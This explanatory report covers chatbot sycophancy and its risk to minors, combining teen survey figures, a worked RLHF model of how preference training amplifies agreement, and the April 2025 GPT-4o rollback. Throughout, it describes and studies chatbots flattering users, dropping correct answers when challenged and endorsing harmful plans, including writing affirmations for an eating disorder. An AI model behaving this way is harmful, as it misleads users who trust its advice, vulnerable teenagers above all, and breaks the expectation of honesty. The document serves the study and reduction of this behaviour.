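# Sycophancy and unreliable advice in chatbots, and the risk to minors

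## What sycophancy is and why young people ask chatbots for advice

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them for homework and office work, and also for questions they might once have taken to a doctor, a parent or a friend. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might praise a weak essay or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Researchers call it social sycophancy when it concerns the user's own conduct or self-image. Such questions may have no factual answer, as when a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a sister.

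A little flattery from a chatbot is usually harmless, but it can do a lot of harm when the user is ill, in distress or planning something dangerous. Many of the people who ask chatbots about such things are under 18.

### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a large language model. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text by having it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The training text may include both medical textbooks and diet forums, and pretraining rewards the likely continuation whether or not it is true.

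A model in that state makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences. They show people two or more answers to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and through it the chatbot can learn whatever people tend to favour, including agreement with them.

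Public chatbots have further layers around the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the developer places before the conversation to set such things as tone and forbidden subjects. Safety classifiers are separate models that label messages or answers as risky so that the product can block, reroute or flag them. Classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content got through because classifiers underestimated its severity.

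The teen version of a chatbot may use the same model as the adult version. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the product OpenAI launched in August 2026 as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate model. Stricter rules for minors therefore have to be applied to a model that already has whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

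### One question, three failures

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has skipped breakfast and lunch for two weeks, finally feels in control, and plans to start skipping dinner on school days too. She asks whether this will work and adds that her mother would only make a fuss.

The chatbot might reply that a growing body doesn't need regular meals as long as it gets enough water. This is false, and a model with bad information might have said it to anyone.

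The reply might instead admire her discipline and help her arrange the week. Everything it says about food could be accurate, but it would still be sycophantic in the strict sense, because it treats a harmful plan as settled just because she has chosen it.

A third reply might miss a warning sign. It might explain, correctly and without praise, how the body uses stored energy, but ignore that she has been missing meals for two weeks, talks about control, intends to go further and doesn't want her mother involved. A school nurse who heard all that would set aside the question about energy and ask how she was.

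One way to tell sycophancy from factual error is to change what the user hopes to hear and keep the facts the same. If the same girl had written that she was worried about a friend who skipped meals, a merely misinformed model would still call the habit harmless, whereas a sycophantic one would now agree that it was worrying. Policy violations are a third category, defined by the developer's own rules. An answer that lists extreme diets in a flat tone can break those rules without flattering anybody, and a warm endorsement of a bad decision may break none of them. An answer can also fall into more than one category. If a model says meals are unnecessary because the girl plainly hopes so, its answer is both false and sycophantic.

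Clinicians who grade chatbots make some of the same distinctions. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a scoring guide for conversations with users at risk of suicide. The guide has separate headings for failing to recognise the risk, validating the user in a way that reinforces harm, and supplying harmful content. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So trained raters can apply such distinctions fairly consistently, at least when the subject is suicide risk and another model plays the user. The guide has no heading for plain medical error, which someone has to check against medical knowledge.

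### How many minors ask, and about what

In a March 2026 online survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, 67% had used a chatbot, according to *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group concerned with children and media. The share rose with age, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet more than half of the youngest group had used a chatbot.

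Children use AI most for entertainment and schoolwork, but personal questions are common too. In the census, 57% of the children who used AI had looked for information or advice about their health or body, 49% had sought advice on decisions about their future, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Among all the children surveyed, including those who did not use AI, about half had used it for questions about their health or body and about a third had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems.

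The health figure may overstate chatbot use, because the definition of AI shown to the children included the summaries at the top of search results. A child who once read such a summary about a rash could truthfully answer yes. The 37% figure is harder to explain this way, since people don't usually discuss their feelings with a search summary.

Most of these children would still confide in a person before a chatbot. When asked whom they would turn to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For health, 12% would turn to a chatbot first, as would 27% of daily AI users. Among the children who rated their own happiness lowest, 16% would turn to a chatbot first about feelings, compared with 2% of the happiest.

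*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a national panel maintained by the research institute RAND. After weighting, 19.2% said they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health, which the survey described as feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That figure includes young adults, who use chatbots this way more than minors do. In the unweighted counts, 23 of 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 (roughly 10%) and 83 of 448 aged 15 to 17 (roughly 19%) had done so.

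The same team had found 13.1% a few months earlier, in February and March 2025 (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). Part of the rise may come from the wording, because the earlier question did not mention stress. Other researchers have asked related questions of American teenagers (Pew Research Center, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*), teenagers in England and Wales (Youth Endowment Fund, *AI and Teenagers*), and students in four Canadian school boards (Nelson Voice, *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students*).

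| Survey | Respondents | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, Nov 2025 | 1,009 in the US, aged 12–21 | Advice about mental health when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| McBain and colleagues, Feb–Mar 2025 | 1,058 in the US, aged 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Pew Research Center, Sept–Oct 2025 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
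| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 in England and Wales, aged 13–17 | Mental-health support | 25% |
| Nelson Voice, May 2025–Mar 2026 | 39,761 in Ontario, grades 4–12 | Help with feelings or advice about relationships | 21% |

A newer figure falls far outside this range. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental-health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Figures of 3% and 25% for such similar populations can hardly measure the same behaviour, and the surveys likelier differ in sampling or wording. The way surveys recruit minors also makes the figures less certain. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reached the Pew report's 1,458 teenagers through parents on a survey panel, and SSRS's *The Common Sense Media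 Census* (2026) describes the same route. Teenagers who hide chatbot use from their parents may well hide it in a questionnaire that came through those parents. A fair reading of the larger surveys is between a tenth and a quarter of teenagers, and none of them supports a more exact number.

It is even harder to establish how many users are in real danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so the percentage amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

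OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement change the estimate a great deal. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand users would produce 800,000 false alarms across 800 million users, while a stricter detector would miss people who hint at suicide without naming it. The estimate also covers users of all ages, so it doesn't show how many are minors.

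### Why some teenagers prefer a chatbot to an adult

Some young people turn to chatbots because they have, or believe they have, nobody else to ask. The research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a study that The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, also worked on. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of respondents with mental-health struggles had used generative AI for support. This group reported more obstacles to professional care than others did, including cost, unsupportive caregivers and not knowing that help existed. Many said that AI felt easier than talking to people they knew and let them avoid being a burden. The foundation's summary of the research adds that 65% turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. That percentage is based on a small group, since even 12% of 1,300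 would be only about 160 people, and not everyone in the sample was struggling.

Hannah Kemp of Surgo Health told MindSite News that a teenager who wants a therapist has to find out what the family's insurance covers and raise the subject with a parent, whereas the chatbot is already on the phone (*1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, 2026). Privacy probably matters as well. In the November 2025 survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told no one about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. This could reflect shame or a wish for privacy, but McBain and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

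Lack of care cannot fully explain why people ask chatbots for advice. In the same survey, people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have consulted a chatbot, and 27.7% of them had done so. These users consult a chatbot in addition to getting professional help, and their doctor may never hear what it advised.

### Are adolescents more open to an agreeable adviser?

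Developmental psychologists commonly describe adolescence as a time when other people's approval matters more, while the ability to check an impulse or weigh a distant consequence is still maturing. They based this description on young people's relationships with family and friends. The argument extends to chatbots roughly as follows. A teenager learns something when a friend gets bored, takes offence or calls a plan stupid. A chatbot can give approval at any hour without those reactions, and teenagers value approval highly and have less practice in doubting it. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist who have seen their adolescent patients take up chatbots, point to the products' simulated empathy and to on-demand replies that feel supportive.

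This argument is plausible but mostly inference, though surveys have measured parts of it. In the Common Sense Media census, only 35% of children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and a quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do. Among lonely children, 45% had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. These figures don't separate cause from effect. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their troubles worse.

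The direct test would be to give teenagers and adults the same agreeable bad advice and compare how often they follow it. The surveys did not do this. The closest evidence is from McBain and colleagues, who found no significant difference between younger and older respondents in how helpful they thought the advice was. But only 23 users in that comparison were under 15, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

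Helpfulness ratings are a doubtful guide to whether the advice is good. Of the young people in that survey who had asked a chatbot about their mental health, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may reflect sycophancy more than the quality of the advice. MindSite News quotes a respondent in the Surgo Health survey who had noticed the sycophancy: "It didn't challenge me. It just tells me what I want to hear."

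## How training on human approval makes a chatbot agree

RLHF can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a chatbot that agrees nearly every time. This follows from the mathematics of the method. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in current chatbots comes from RLHF, because several teams reported in 2026 that the behaviour is often well established before RLHF begins.

### From raters' choices to a trained chatbot

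Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up her cold and asks how long to take them. One possible answer suggests a week. Another explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics won't help. The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward, and the difference between the two rewards predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The usual formula for this prediction is the Bradley-Terry model:

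P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The formula gives 50% if the rewards are equal, about 60% if A's is higher by 0.4, and about 88% if A's is higher by 2.

A chatbot trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer also charges a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Training tries to maximise

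average reward − β × (distance from the starting behaviour)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting, and a small β lets training change the chatbot more to increase reward.

The result is easiest to see if there are only two kinds of answer, agreeing and correcting. Let p₀ be the share of agreeing answers before training and p the share afterwards, and let agreement earn Δr more reward than correction. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

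p × Δr − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(Δr/β)

Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(Δr/β). If the reward gap Δr is 0.4, which means that raters prefer agreement about 60% of the time, and β is 0.1, the multiplier is e^4, or about 55. A model that agreed half the time before training had odds of 1 to 1. After training, its odds are 55 to 1, and it agrees about 98% of the time. The table gives the share of agreeing answers after training for the same gap and other starting points.

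| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

With β = 1, a model that began at 50% ends up agreeing exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. With a smaller β, it agrees far more often than they preferred. The result also depends on the starting point, because the formula multiplies the model's existing tendency to agree, and a model that almost never agrees with a falsehood has little to multiply. Training can also reduce agreement. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 0.1 cuts agreement from 50% to 2%.

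The calculation makes strong assumptions: all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model has learned those choices perfectly, and training reaches the true optimum. Real training only approximates this, and the values of 0.4 and 0.1 are illustrations. Real answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, so Δr stands for the reward gap that remains after counting those differences.

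Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, dropped the assumption that every agreeing answer receives the same reward. They proved that under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few very persuasive agreeing answers can make the chatbot more sycophantic even when corrections score higher on average. They also showed that sycophancy doesn't necessarily rise when raters favour agreement in most comparisons, because a few cases where raters overwhelmingly reject it can outweigh many where they narrowly prefer it.

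To test the prediction, they took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had an ordinary chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the difference in reward predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. It also means that stronger optimisation made the answers more truthful on most of the prompts, even though the researchers had designed those prompts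 to invite agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the bias may be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They also derived the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from adding sycophancy. When there are two possible answers, this amounts to subtracting Δr from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. A developer would need to detect such answers reliably, and a chatbot in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

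### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Much of this research goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four behaviours. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, although they could name the right poet if asked. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

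To test whether human preferences could be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, and the team used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured more truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Even so, a 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, and with β at 0.1 that gap would raise a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 92%, if nothing else offset it.

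Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement of the mistake. The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

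The 95% figure may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because the bare corrections gave no details. The endorsements were also unusually persuasive, since the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, and the human raters could not look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how raters and reward models respond to very polished falsehoods, which a capable but sycophantic model might well produce.

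When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among sampled answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes went up. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers thought earlier training probably also contributed.

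Their analysis did not establish how often the raters were right to prefer agreement, which is appropriate when the user is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore graded whether each user's claim was valid. It examined three collections of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, very close to the figure in the worked example. The rate was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers, but only 52% in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

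Much of that preference, however, occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. The collections differed on claims that called for correction. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, preferred answers were 23.4 points more agreeable than rejected ones in Chatbot Arena, but slightly less agreeable in Community Alignment. The results apparently depend a great deal on who does the rating and under what instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate preferences can cause trouble, because a model rewarded for agreeing when users are right may learn to agree in general. They did not train a model on the data to test this.

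Developers increasingly use another AI model as the rater, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement; the one for supportiveness favored answers that "validate their views". The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the grades. Versions trained to show these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, against 36.9% for versions trained to show the opposite, and the gap widened steadily during training. But the researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, versions trained to show a value agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites for some values and less often for others.

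### Training a chatbot to be warm

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Developers normally use supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RLHF to teach a model to follow instructions.

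The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions made more errors on all four.

| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

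After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found an average rise of 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages in its main text. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models say the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, while a warm model might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

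The gap in error rates between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness had no clear effect. When the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional. Sad users with mistaken beliefs are therefore among the people a warm chatbot serves worst, and many teenagers who confide in chatbots must sometimes fit that description.

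Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to make sure that warmth itself was responsible:

- They looked for general damage to the models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- They allowed for length, because warm answers were shorter. The rise in errors was still 6.99 points.
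- They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, and the cold versions consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones.
- They asked untrained models to be warm through the system prompt. Errors often rose again, but less, and less consistently.

The cold versions are the most convincing control because they went through the same procedure on the same material. The researchers acknowledge that cold and warm writing may still differ in ways other than warmth. GPT-4o may also have softened some facts when it rewrote the replies, which would have taught the models vagueness directly. The team compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals, a small sample for ruling this out. But the main finding held for every model they tried, and the warmth training used no human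 preference judgments.

### Agreement learned before RLHF

If imitating warm text can make a model sycophantic, ordinary training text may do so too. To test this, researchers need copies of a model saved at each stage of training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish such copies of their chatbots, so researchers use smaller, open models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 model versions from five training lines and found two behaviours with different origins. When a prompt included someone's claim about the right answer, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards it, and they shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who is usually wrong. This looks like imitation, because in ordinary text a claim before an answer is often a clue to it.

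The results were different when the researchers challenged a model's correct answers in conversation. When they objected without giving a reason or an alternative answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training gave in more often, and most of the released models did so on more than half of their least confident answers. When the objection named a wrong alternative, the models with later training adopted it in 61 to 100% of cases, and several dropped high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, meaning that the model treats the user's disagreement as something to obey. It was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and in one model family, Tülu 3, preference training reduced it.

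In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion after running three sycophancy tests on three model families. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four data sets with the strongest internal signs of sycophancy were all fine-tuning data sets.

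The researchers acknowledge, however, that much of the fine-tuning data consists of answers written by leading chatbots, which had been through preference training. Human approval could therefore still be the original source of the sycophancy.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can pass on sycophancy even when the data contains no examples of a chatbot caving in. The study examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. At that stage, the share of correct answers the model gave up under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. In half of the training pairs, the developers had simply labelled the answer of a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and that of a much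 smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When the researchers trained on this half alone, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%.

So a model can learn sycophancy from answers that don't look sycophantic to anyone. Removing suspicious examples doesn't help much either. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a follow-up on the same model, filtering out 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

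These studies do not fully agree, even about OLMo 3 7B. Blank and colleagues found that its sycophancy more than doubled during preference training, while Yang and colleagues measured a rise of 3.3 points on their own test of giving in to objections. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, put a moral verdict in the conversation and then had the user contradict it. On that test, the model's later training as a whole made the standard Instruct version yield less. The extra probability of dropping the verdict under pressure had jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 earlier, when the developers first mixed instruction-following examples into the training text. The three teams used different questions and forms of pressure, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

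Huang and Cai followed 30 training lines. Most showed sycophancy before fine-tuning or preference training, and those stages increased it in some lines and reduced it in others. The stages had a stronger influence on which questions a model yields on than on its overall level of sycophancy. Two models built from the same pretrained base could give in on different questions, so a clean result for one doesn't reliably predict a clean result for the other.

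There is direct evidence in open models for both imitation and overly ready compliance. RLHF and related methods can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the training data. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

### Memory and personal profiles

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Many chatbots store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a claim. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect weakened when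 a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

Only the profile changed, so this is direct experimental evidence. But the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't show how often the problem arises in practice. The user's manner mattered even without a profile. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot.

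Other tests had similar results, with exceptions. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored profiles were associated with more agreement in several models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for excessive personalisation, includes a variant of sycophancy specific to chatbots with memory, in which the model confirms that it remembers something the user never told it.

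### Commercial pressure

In the online discussions collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many people described sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep them coming back. The incentive does exist. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers tune their models to immediate user satisfaction and have little reason to curb a trait that encourages people to use the product.

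Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, used an economic model to show that a company could profit from sycophancy even if users did not reward agreement. In their model, the company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised, and users cannot tell how reliable it is on a given subject. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by slanting some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating in the opposite direction.

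None of this establishes that a company has made a chatbot sycophantic on purpose. Users' suspicions are not evidence of a developer's motives, and an economic model can only show that a motive would make sense. Commercial pressure could also make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone intending it, if a company trains on users' ratings because satisfied users are good for business and the ratings happen to favour agreement. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, which fits this explanation better than a deliberate plan. Proof of a plan would have to come from inside a company, for example records showing that managers knew a model was sycophantic and kept it that way to retain users.

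## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and attempts to train agreement out

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company then published two accounts of the mistake, which describe the training and release of a commercial chatbot in unusual detail.

### How the update reached users

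OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, the company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Teams often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model.

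The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users may also click it because they disliked a correct answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

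Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on prepared questions, known as offline tests, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, and the users given the new model seemed to like it.

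Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process did not test for it. Its research on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot, was not part of that process either.

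OpenAI had good test results, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice has got worse.

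The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

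After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and publish known limitations with each update.

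The earlier account had proposed giving long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a click made seconds after reading an answer, but people can stay satisfied for months with an adviser who never contradicts them.

### What the episode shows about cause

The update clearly made ChatGPT more sycophantic, since the previous version was more balanced and OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring it. It is much less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second account, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

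To separate the causes, the company would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the three changes. Neither account reports such an experiment.

The formula for training on human approval shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the original reward signals score a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.2 towards agreement. If the model agreed half the time before training and β, the penalty for drifting, is 0.1, the results are as follows.

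| Changes included | Reward for agreement minus reward for correction | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| One | −0.3 | 5% |
| Two | −0.1 | 27% |
| All three | +0.1 | 73% |

A team that tested each change alone would see agreement rise from under 1% to about 5%, and might miss or accept the increase. These numbers are invented, and real changes need not add up so neatly, but the example is consistent with OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually.

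The reward signals may not be the whole explanation. Each update also involves new supervised fine-tuning, and in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, this stage generally increased social sycophancy the most. In one of them, SmolLM3, the share of answers that gave in to a user's objection rose from 24.5% just before fine-tuning to 53.4% just after it. OpenAI has not said whether the fine-tuning examples in the April update contributed. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

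### Training a model to disagree

One remedy is to train the model on synthetic examples. A developer takes questions with known answers, adds a randomly chosen user opinion to each, and trains the model to give the correct answer every time. For example, half the invented users might say that antibiotics cure colds and half that they don't, while the target answer stays the same. This should teach the model not to treat a user's opinion as evidence of what is true.

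This addresses chatbots' tendency to shift towards a user's claim, which Yao and colleagues traced to pretraining. It may do less to stop them giving in to objections, which the same researchers traced to later training. To reduce that, a developer would probably also need training conversations in which the user objects without a good reason and the chatbot politely keeps its answer.

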